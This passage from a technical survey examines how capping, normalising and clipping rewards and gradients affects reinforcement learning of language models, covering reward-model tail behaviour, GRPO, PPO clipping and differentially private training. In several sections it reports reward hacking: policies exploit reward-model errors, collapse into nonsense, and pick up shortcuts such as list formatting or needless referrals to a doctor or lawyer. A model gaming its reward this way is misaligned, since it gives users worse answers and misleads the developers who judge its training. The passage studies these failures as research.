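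The top scores can also go to wrong replies. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines highly ranked reward models on problems with checkable answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If scores were normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones, a wrong answer would be about 200 times as likely as a correct one to score above 5.

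In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) observed the consequences without training. They drew up to 1,024 replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the winning score kept rising, but accuracy typically rose at first and then fell. A cap removes the reward for raising the score past a set limit.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to text the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the reply's true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that is, if

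$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model, but with probability $c/t$ produces replies scoring above a huge threshold $t$. Those replies add at least $c$ to the average score. If the starting model produces them with probability $q$, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is roughly $(c/t)\log\big((c/t)/q\big)$.

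With $c = 10$ and a heavy tail in which $q = 1/t^2$, the KL divergence is about 0.09 nats at a threshold of $t = 1{,}000$ and below 0.0002 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy gains ten points or more for almost no penalty, and true quality need not improve at all. With a light tail, $q = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence stays at about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

Kwa and his co-authors call the heavy-tailed failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A bounded reward prevents this failure because no reply can score high enough to offset its rarity. The bound must apply to each reply's score. Bounding only the policy's average score doesn't prevent the failure, because a few enormous scores can still raise that average.

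"Catastrophic Goodhart" reports tests of two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text raised Starling's score by only about 1.9 points, and a language model trained to produce that text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. These results are reassuring because light-tailed scores suggest that the reward models' errors are also light-tailed, though they do not prove it.

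Hsu and colleagues later estimated the tails of the score distribution separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 replies each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But they rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many replies scored close to the maximum. This differs from Kwa's definition, under which a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model to attack a newer Skywork reward model by searching for token sequences with abnormal scores. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal curve's. The score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model not used in training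 rose and then fell. Measurements on ordinary text are therefore a poor guide to how a reward model scores the text a policy produces when trained to maximize that score.

The same researchers tested a remedy that doesn't change the scores. They replaced the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes the model much more heavily for making a rare reply far more likely. When they made the rewards artificially heavy-tailed, quality as measured by a stronger reward model collapsed under the KL penalty but mostly rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalty.

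Light tails do not make a reward model safe to maximise either. Kwa and his co-authors have a positive result for light tails, but it assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which they say seems false in practice.

### Nine ways to train the same model

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared reward caps directly with alternatives. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on good replies. They also trained a reward model from the same base, and it picked the preferred reply in about 70% of test comparisons. They then trained the policy for one pass over about 33,000 examples with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. PPO's own clipping limits changes in the policy's probabilities, not the rewards.

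One of the nine variants used raw scores. Three changed the reward model: WARM averages the weights of several models, ODIN separates length from quality, and Reg discourages large scores. The other five transformed the scores:

- Mean-SD subtracts a running mean $\mu$ and divides by a running standard deviation $s$.
- Clip limits each score to between $\mu - s$ and $\mu + s$.
- Min-max rescales scores by the running minimum and maximum.
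- LSC is the log-sigmoid method of Wang and colleagues.
- PAR (Preference As Reward) is Fu and colleagues' own method.

PAR compares the score $r$ with the scores of $M$ reference replies, which the starting model writes for the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

This score is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new reply to a reference reply, averaged over the references. The default was ten references, but one worked about as well.

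Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the trained models against the fine-tuned starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below correct for DeepSeek-V3's bias toward long answers, and 50% means no improvement.

| Variant | Win rate after one epoch (%) | Win rate at best checkpoint (%) | Average length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.10 | 70.48 | 2,008 |
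| WARM | 60.67 | 70.03 | 1,073 |
| ODIN | 0.00 | 68.96 | 3,672 |
| Reg | 0.00 | 69.44 | 1,868 |
| Mean-SD | 0.03 | 69.88 | 3,183 |
| Clip | 0.00 | 70.55 | 3,096 |
| Min-max | 66.98 | 68.95 | 1,159 |
| LSC | 47.56 | 72.24 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 69.43 | 1,207 |

Five variants collapsed, but PAR and min-max did not. By the end of the epoch, the policy trained on raw scores answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with mock-poetic nonsense about cosmic threads and nebulae. In a longer, two-epoch test, only PAR avoided collapse.

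The nine best checkpoints lie within about 3.3 points of each other, and the one trained on raw scores beat PAR's. Fu and colleagues picked these checkpoints by win rate on their own test set, which is why PAR's "best" checkpoint can score slightly below its final one on AlpacaEval. The cap gave developers more time to stop training before the model got worse, but it did not produce a better model. The extra time matters most when developers rarely test the model or when their tests miss the same flaws as the reward model.

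### Moving limits and fixed ceilings

Clipping at $\mu \pm s$ did no better than using raw scores, probably in part because the limits rise as the policy learns to score higher, including by hacking the reward model. Suppose scores early in training have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The upper limit is then 2, so a reply that scores 8 through some trick is clipped to 2. Once the average score reaches 6, with the same spread, the limit is 8 and the same reply keeps its full score.

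A fixed ceiling cannot drift in this way. In separate two-epoch runs, Fu and colleagues replaced the reward with $\min(r, c)$ for a constant $c$, such as 5.0, and found that lower ceilings reduced hacking. In the main comparison, the variants with raw scores, mean-SD, clipping and LSC all began to show hacking when the average proxy reward reached about 6, which is just above a ceiling of 5.0.

The drift explanation is plausible but untested, because Fu and colleagues did not run clipping with $\mu$ and $s$ frozen at their initial values. Min-max scaling also has moving limits, yet training with it lasted the epoch.

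Some of the benefit attributed to bounding rewards may come from making them smaller relative to the KL penalty. If scores have ranged over 20 points, min-max scaling turns a one-point improvement into a reward of 0.05 but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty becomes 20 times as strong relative to the reward. PAR has a similar effect, because the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds one quarter, so a one-point improvement raises the reward by at most 0.25. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

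Fixed ceilings have two drawbacks. First, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect the reward model's training, so a score of 5 may be excellent for one prompt and ordinary for another. PAR addresses this with reference replies, and sigmoids without a reference did worse. Second, all replies above a hard ceiling get the same score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping reduced hacking but sometimes left the model worse aligned than raw scores did, because it erased the distinction between acceptable and excellent replies.

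### The bottom of the scale

The case for capping high scores does not apply to low ones. Training pushes a policy toward high-scoring replies, so the policy learns to exploit replies that the reward model overrates. When the reward model underrates replies, the policy may miss some good ones, but training does not amplify the error. Fu and colleagues likewise found low-scoring regions safer to optimise.

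Several methods flatten both ends of the score range anyway. If scores follow a normal curve, clipping at one standard deviation below the mean ($\mu - s$) gives the worst 16% of replies the same reward, so dangerous advice can get the same reward as a dull answer. The sigmoid has much the same effect, but it flattens scores smoothly. The table shows what three transformations do to a reply's score relative to the reference.

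| Score minus reference | Ceiling at 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00005 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.0067 | −5.0067 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

Under the sigmoid, replies at −5 and −10 earn almost identical rewards. The log-sigmoid, which Wang and colleagues recommend, keeps them about 5 points apart and still flattens the top. Its formula is

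$$u = \log \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

which is nearly a straight line below the reference and nearly constant above it.

The difference can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose a risky policy scores 2 on 99 replies out of 100 and −10 on the other, while a cautious policy always scores 1.9. On raw scores, the cautious policy has the slightly higher average, 1.9 to 1.88. Under the sigmoid, the risky policy has the higher average, 0.872 to 0.870, and it still would if the bad reply scored −1,000. Under the log-sigmoid, the cautious policy has the higher average, −0.14 to −0.23, and any policy with a constant raw score above about 1.4 would also beat the risky one.

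Wang and colleagues derived their formula from the goal of making the policy write as the starting model would if it wrote only good replies, meaning replies that people would prefer to the reference. Maximising the logarithm of the probability that a reply is good, with a KL penalty, achieves this.

They tested the method with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for the prompt, and the reference for harmlessness was the score of a stock refusal. At similar distances from the starting model, the transformed reward produced fewer very high and very low scores. It also reduced two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists, which can make them seem helpful, and telling users to consult a doctor or lawyer, which can make answers seem harmless.

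The log-sigmoid also stops a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another. Suppose one reply scores 6 points above the reference for helpfulness and 6 below it for harmlessness, while a second reply matches the reference on both. Their raw totals are equal. With log-sigmoids, the totals are about −6.0 and −1.4, so training with a KL weight of 1 favours the second reply by a factor of about 100.

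All this depends on the reward model giving harmful replies low scores. If its training comparisons contained no examples of a particular harm, its low scores carry no information about that harm. Some developers train a separate cost model for harm instead.

### The price in variance

Keeping the differences between very low scores makes training noisier. For the risky policy above, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.09 with the sigmoid and 0.98 with the log-sigmoid, even though raising a reply's score from 1 to 2 adds a similar amount of reward under both (0.15 and 0.19). If the bad reply scored −100, the standard deviation would stay at 0.09 with the sigmoid but rise to 9.9 with the log-sigmoid. A few extreme values can then dominate the critic's training, as with the uncapped speed penalty.

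One of Fu and colleagues' two theoretical arguments for bounded rewards is that if every reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their runs used $\gamma = 1$, which makes this limit infinite. However, the variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is still at most one quarter, and the critic's loss was indeed steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

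Their second argument is that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy updates among all rewards whose average equals the preference probability. This assumes that the preference probability is the right thing to maximise. Someone who cares how bad the worst replies are would want to maximise a different quantity, which the theorem doesn't cover.

LSC's results in the nine-way comparison fit the idea that a long lower tail harms training, but do not establish it. LSC had the highest peak, 72.24%, and then fell to 47.56%. The top of the scale probably did not cause the fall, since LSC's and PAR's curves flatten almost identically there (at 3 points above the reference, their slopes are 0.047 and 0.045). However, LSC used a higher reference than PAR, so its reward levelled off later.

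A low floor is a possible compromise, and there is one small test of the idea. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to answer questions about long documents and rewards them for quoting useful passages. A second model's loss measures how hard each quotation is to predict, first without the question and document ($L_0$) and then with them ($L_1$). The reward is $1 - L_1/L_0$, which cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit.

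Adding a floor at −1 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall score on the LongBench v2 benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98, with gains on all five subsets. But when the researchers retested the model without the floor using three random seeds, its scores ranged from 35.79 to 37.77, with a standard deviation of 1.04, which is larger than the 0.75-point gain. The floor didn't visibly hurt performance, but it may not have improved it.

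The result also doesn't transfer easily to scores that measure harm. A score of −1 means the document made the quotation twice as hard to predict, and such a quotation is already useless, so a score of −20 is no worse in practice. With dangerous advice, an equivalent difference in score could separate advice that wastes an afternoon from advice that causes a death.

### The hidden cap in group normalisation

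GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) caps rewards even when nobody has asked it to. It dispenses with PPO's critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ replies, and each reply's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}.$$

Suppose all the replies earn the same reward except one, which earns $d$ less. The mean falls by $d/G$, so the bad reply lies $d(G-1)/G$ below the mean and each of the others lies $d/G$ above it. The standard deviation is

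$$\text{SD}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{d^2(G-1)^2}{G^2} + (G-1)\frac{d^2}{G^2}\right]} = \frac{d\sqrt{G-1}}{G}.$$

Dividing gives the bad reply an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and each of the others $+1/\sqrt{G-1}$, so the severity $d$ cancels out. In a group of 16, the bad reply gets −3.87 whether its reward was −10, −1,000 or only a hundredth of a point below the rest. (Some versions of GRPO compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which gives −3.75.) The same effect produced the warehouse robot's −9.95 in a batch of 100 episodes, since $\sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$.

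In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove that no advantage in a group of $G$ replies can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, whatever the rewards. They also show that an outlier damages the rest of the group. If eight replies have a reward of 1 and eight have a reward of 0, the advantages of the two sets differ by 2. If one of the 0s becomes −10, the gap in advantage between the 1s and the remaining 0s shrinks to 0.39. If it becomes −1,000, the gap is 0.004, and the policy learns almost nothing about which ordinary replies were better. Ordinary clipping also hides an outlier's severity, but it protects the other data from the outlier, which group normalisation does not.

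How often a bad reply occurs still affects how strongly training discourages it. If $k$ of the $G$ replies are equally bad, each gets $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, so in a group of 16, a single bad reply gets −3.87, while two bad replies get −2.65 each. But over a whole training run, the total push against a rare, disastrous kind of reply depends on how many groups it appears in, and hardly at all on how much harm it does.

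The cap also applies to high scores, which may help to explain why Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with GRPO. Their groups had five replies, so no reply could have an advantage above 2, however high its score. The researchers themselves credit the absence of a critic. Linear transformations such as min-max scaling made no difference, because the normalisation cancels them, and PAR did slightly better than raw scores late in training.

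GRPO is not immune, however. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of tasks against a fixed Skywork reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a reward model also used GRPO, with eight replies per group. Normalisation limits the size of each step, but many steps in the same direction can still change a policy substantially.

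### Variants that keep the scale

The simplest way to restore severity is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO Done Right* (Dr. GRPO) does this and only subtracts the group mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as the step that changes GRPO's objective. Without it, if 15 replies earn 0, a sixteenth that earns −10 has an advantage of −9.4, and one that earns −1,000 has an advantage of −937.5. The update again reflects severity, but it can also be enormous, which is why engineers normalised rewards in the first place.

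Removing the division can have benefits unrelated to disasters. When the replies to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is the reward model's noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of replies when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry model. Dropping it made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free, such as a check on a final answer. The distortion is most extreme in groups of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

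*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses an intermediate method that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so groups whose rewards differ more produce larger updates. This raises the cap on advantages without removing it. A worse reply gets a larger penalty up to a point, but a single extreme reward cannot make the update arbitrarily large. In a batch of 64 groups of 16 replies, where ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a single reply at −10 gets an advantage of about −9. One at −1,000 gets only about −30, because it inflates the batch's standard deviation.

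Li and colleagues deliberately cap outliers. Before normalising, their method measures each reward's distance $u$ from a robust estimate of the group's centre and replaces $u$ with $u/\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}$, which never exceeds $\kappa$ in size. With $\kappa = 5$, distances of −10 and −1,000 become about −4.5 and −5, so neither can obscure the differences among the other replies. The method outperformed a standard algorithm in mathematical reasoning, summarisation and tool-call annotation, and it resisted deliberately corrupted rewards better. It suits pipelines where most extreme rewards are errors. If most are real, $\kappa$ needs to be larger than the distance produced by the worst harm the reward is meant to capture.

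## Clipping gradients and loss terms

A reward or label that reaches the training algorithm unchanged can still lose most of its effect there. An example's gradient gives the direction in which to change a neural network's parameters to improve its result on that example, and the gradient's norm is its size. Training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step along the average. Rare disasters and wrong labels both tend to produce large gradients, and engineers limit these because one huge step can ruin a network.

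### Whole batches and single examples

Clipping a gradient $g$ to a maximum norm $C$ leaves small gradients alone and scales large ones down:

$$\mathrm{clip}_C(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

Most training applies this formula to the batch's average gradient. Some methods apply it to each example's gradient before averaging, which has a very different effect on rare cases.

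Suppose a batch contains 99 ordinary examples with gradient norm 1 and one rare case with gradient norm 50, and all the gradients point the same way. The average gradient has norm 1.49, and the rare case contributes 50/149 of it, or 34%. Clipping the average to norm 1 shrinks the update by a third but leaves the rare case's share at 34%. Clipping each example's gradient to norm 1 before averaging cuts that share to 1%.

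Per-example clipping can also change the direction of the update. If the rare case's gradient is at right angles to the others, the raw update points 27° away from the ordinary examples' direction. Batch clipping keeps that angle, while per-example clipping reduces it to 0.6°. If the rare case's gradient instead has a norm of 150 and points the opposite way from the others, per-example clipping reverses the update, so that it follows the other 99 examples instead of the rare case.

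Batch clipping keeps the direction of each update, but it can still change where training ends up because it shrinks updates from batches with extreme cases more than others. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, and ordinary examples have gradients of norm 1 that all point the same way. Nine batches contain only ordinary examples, and a tenth also contains one example with norm 2,000 that points the opposite way. The ten raw updates add up to 9 + 0.99 − 20 = −10.01. After batch clipping at 1, they add up to 9 − 1 = 8, so clipping reverses the direction of the total update. This helps if the extreme example was mislabeled, but does harm if it was a real collision.

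### Clipped prediction errors and the Huber loss

When a network predicts a number, engineers can limit the prediction error $e$ instead. Under the usual squared-error loss, $e^2/2$, a few huge errors can dominate training, as they did with the uncapped speed penalty. The Huber loss, from the same 1964 work by Peter Huber as the contamination model, grows more slowly for large errors:

$$H_\delta(e) = \begin{cases} e^2/2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta, \\ \delta\,(|e| - \delta/2) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

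The slope of the Huber loss is the error clipped to $[-\delta, \delta]$, so training with this loss is equivalent to clipping the errors in squared-error training. DQN limited its prediction errors to ±1 in this way.

The single number that minimises squared error is the mean, and the one that minimises absolute error is the median. The Huber loss gives a value in between, close to the median when $\delta$ is small and equal to the mean when $\delta$ is large enough. For the warehouse robot's risky policy, the median reward is 1 and the mean is −0.001. With $\delta$ up to about 1,000, the Huber estimate $m$ satisfies

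$$0.999\,(1 - m) = 0.001\,\delta, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 - \delta/999.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the estimate is 0.999, even though the rewards are unclipped. The estimate falls below the safe policy's 0.5 only when $\delta$ exceeds about 500.

A clipping limit that adapts to the data can push the estimate all the way to the median. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, using data with 60% of points near 0 and 40% near 1, so the true mean is 0.4. Their limit shrinks whenever fewer than half of the errors exceed it. Once the estimate is close to 0, only the errors from the 40% near 1 exceed the limit, so the limit keeps shrinking. Eventually every point has about the same influence, the 60% near 0 outweigh the rest, and the estimate settles at 0. If the points lay exactly at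 0 and 1, a fixed limit of 0.3 would give 0.2, and any fixed limit of 0.6 or more would give the correct 0.4.

### Rare classes in differentially private training

The best measurements of per-example clipping come from differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a norm $C$ and adds random noise proportional to $C$. Clipping only the gradient of the whole batch would not be enough, because a single record could still set the direction of an update. Since DP-SGD limits the influence of every record, a model trained with it will also have trouble learning from a disaster that appears in only one record.

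Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the effects of clipping and noise separately. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, about a twelfth of the number of each other digit. Without clipping or noise, the network recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. Either clipping or noise alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was still 98%.

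Clipping and noise do far more damage together because clipping shrinks the rare class's signal to roughly the size of the noise. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. When the researchers added noise without clipping, the 8s' gradients had norms above 20, which they think was large enough to outweigh the noise. With both clipping and noise, the average gradient for 8s, measured before clipping, rose to 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. The network was still getting many 8s wrong, but the clipped and noisy updates were too weak to correct the errors.

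So clipping alone can explain only four of the 20 lost points. But a rare disaster would usually have fewer than 500 examples to learn from. With 50 examples of the digit, the private network could not learn it at all.

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the digit experiment and found a larger gap. Accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for the rare digit and by 7 for the others. However, they cite work on emotion recognition in which no group consistently lost more accuracy than the rest. Besides rarity, the size of a group's gradients matters, and a group with larger gradients loses more accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on nature photographs, the private model recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

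### Wrong size and wrong direction

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, examined why per-example clipping hurts rare classes. They again made 8s rare, left out the noise, and trained two networks. The first took steps in the correct direction but of the size that clipping would give them, and it recognised 93.5% of 8s and 99.0% of 2s. The second took steps of the correct size but in the direction that clipping would give them, and it recognised 84.1% of 8s and 96.8% of 2s.

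The first network's steps resemble those of batch clipping, so the result suggests that batch clipping does much less harm to rare classes. A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but errors in direction accumulate when training keeps clipping the same group's gradients.

Esipova and colleagues therefore multiply every gradient in a batch by the same factor, $C/Z$, where $Z$ is a running estimate of the largest norm. Only gradients above $Z$ get clipped. In the batch of 100 examples, setting $C = 1$ and $Z = 50$ would reduce the ordinary gradients to 0.02 and the rare one to 1, which preserves the rare case's 34% share. But the average update shrinks from 1.49 to about 0.03, while the privacy noise stays the same size.

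The method still worked better overall. In a separate set of private training runs, it raised accuracy on 8s from 26.3% to 65.5% and accuracy on 2s from 89.0% to 92.0%. Without privacy, accuracy was 84.3% on 8s and 98.0% on 2s. An earlier version of the method, which discards gradients above $Z$ instead of clipping them, reached 62.0% on 8s.

### A minimum limit and a smooth limit

Zhao and colleagues found that adaptive methods, including the one from Esipova and colleagues, can suppress the groups they are meant to protect. As the network learns the common cases, their gradients shrink and the limit shrinks with them, as in the example with points near 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum for the limit.

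They tested this on digits with rare 8s and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in which some classes look alike. Accuracy on the worst class was more than 10 points higher with a minimum clipping limit than with adaptive clipping that had no minimum. It was 5 points higher than with a constant limit and 7 points higher than with automatic clipping, which rescales nearly all gradients to the same norm. Setting the minimum to 0.1 for every dataset worked almost as well as tuning it for each one. A very small limit can still be better when noise is the main source of error, because the noise shrinks with the limit.

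Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve:

$$\bar g = g \cdot \tanh\left(\frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

They combined this with an adaptive limit and tested it on hospital records and income data. Differences in loss between sex, age or ethnic groups were up to 87% smaller than with DP-SGD and up to 48% smaller than with ordinary adaptive clipping. The method had the smallest gap in seven of nine comparisons, and its accuracy was never more than one point below adaptive clipping's. With a fixed limit, however, smoothing did not reliably reduce the gaps.

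The formula does little for the most extreme cases. With $C = 1$, gradients with norms of 1, 50 and 1,000 end up with norms of 0.76, 0.9999 and almost exactly 1. In the batch of 100, the rare case's share rises only from 1% to 1.3%. Smooth clipping therefore preserves differences between moderately large gradients, but a disaster's gradient still ends up about the same size as any other hard example's.

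### PPO's limit on changes in probability

PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms that trained the chatbots in the previous section, limit how far each update can move the policy. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. After sampling a batch of replies from the current policy, the training algorithm may make several updates with them. For each token, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ of the token's new probability to its old one and maximises

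$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage (which group normalisation has already capped in GRPO) and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If $A$ is positive and $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the expression stops depending on $\rho$, so the token's gradient is zero. The same happens if $A$ is negative and $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Despite its name, PPO's clipping therefore works like trimming, because a token past the limit contributes nothing more to that update.

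The limit has no effect on the first update after sampling if the algorithm computes the old and new probabilities identically from the same parameters, because every ratio then equals 1 (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). It matters when engineers reuse a batch many times.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows why the limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops being reinforced once its probability reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would stop at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restrains it. The limit resets with each new batch of replies. If the first token's probability rose by exactly 20% per batch, it would take about 22 batches to reach 0.5, and the token would have to appear in every batch.

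For harmful actions, the lower limit matters more. An action with a probability of 0.01 stops being penalised once its probability falls to 0.008, whether its advantage is −1 or −1,000. A more severe penalty can lower the probability faster, and a large step may overshoot the limit, but the limit stays the same. At 20% per batch, reducing the probability to 0.0001 would take about 21 batches in which the action occurs, and the action becomes rarer after each one. As a safeguard, the formula keeps the penalty's full gradient if a harmful action becomes more likely.

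### Rare tokens are not rare disasters

Most research on PPO's clipping concerns rare tokens, which may have nothing to do with rare disasters. A token is rare if the model seldom chooses it in a particular context. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a small model trained on mathematics, the tokens the upper limit blocked most often included "the", "1", "Let", "Wait" and "Next". Conversely, a reply that recommends a fatal dose may consist entirely of likely tokens.

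Researchers designed the remedies for rare tokens to improve reasoning. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28, a change known as Clip-Higher, and keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Raising the limit gives them slightly more room, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. With Clip-Higher added, the system's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) summarises other variants, which set different limits for likely and unlikely tokens.

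A higher limit was less effective for the Chinese company MiniMax, which made 16 rounds of updates with each batch. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of course in the model's reasoning, exceeded the limit after the first update and contributed nothing to the later ones. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps every token and caps its weight instead. Each token contributes

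$$\min(\rho,\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\; A\; \nabla \log \pi(\text{token}),$$

where the last factor is the direction that makes the token more likely, and the training algorithm treats the weight as a constant. If a token with a positive advantage has tripled in probability, PPO drops it, while CISPO gives it the maximum weight. In a test on AIME 2024, CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps.

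CISPO also sets no lower limit on a token's weight. If the probability of a harmful token has halved, PPO stops penalising it, but CISPO keeps penalising it with a weight of 0.5. This might help suppress rare harmful behaviour, but MiniMax's comparison measured only mathematical performance.

### Clipping, entropy and random rewards

Ratio clipping also changes a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over tokens. When entropy is low, the model gives nearly the same reply every time. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, describes a feedback loop in which clipping limits how much the probability of unlikely tokens can rise, the model explores less, and likely patterns become more dominant.

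Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping unlikely tokens from gaining probability, while the lower limit raises entropy by stopping them from losing probability. To isolate these effects, they trained models with random rewards, which contain no information about which replies are good. With both limits at 0.2, the upper one had the stronger effect and entropy fell.

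The result depends on how concentrated a trained language model's probabilities are. At 63% of positions in one model, a single token had at least 99% of the probability before reinforcement learning began. Clipping caused no such drift in an untrained network, whose probabilities were nearly uniform.

Park and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with real rewards for mathematics. Removing the upper limit increased the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. Average accuracy per attempt barely changed, at 38.0% and 38.2%. The model kept a wider range of approaches but did not become more reliable. If harmful replies are among the unlikely ones, lower entropy would make them rarer in use but also harder to find by sampling before release.

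Researchers disagree about whether clipping itself can improve a model trained on random rewards. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards improved the mathematical performance of some of Alibaba's Qwen models, and attributed the gains to the upper clipping limit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with and without clipping. The limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and performance often improved without it, so clipping does not explain the gains. Clipping did consistently lower entropy.

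Chen and colleagues also found good reason to keep the limit. When they trained another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply.

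## Dropping the training examples with the highest loss

Clipping an example's gradient leaves the example some influence on the model. Many pipelines instead delete the examples that the model fits worst, on the theory that their labels are probably wrong. Classification pipelines usually measure fit by the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The loss is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

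### Fit, rank, drop and refit

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, look for the model and the subset of the data that fit each other best. If $n$ is the number of examples and $q$ the fraction to keep, the goal is

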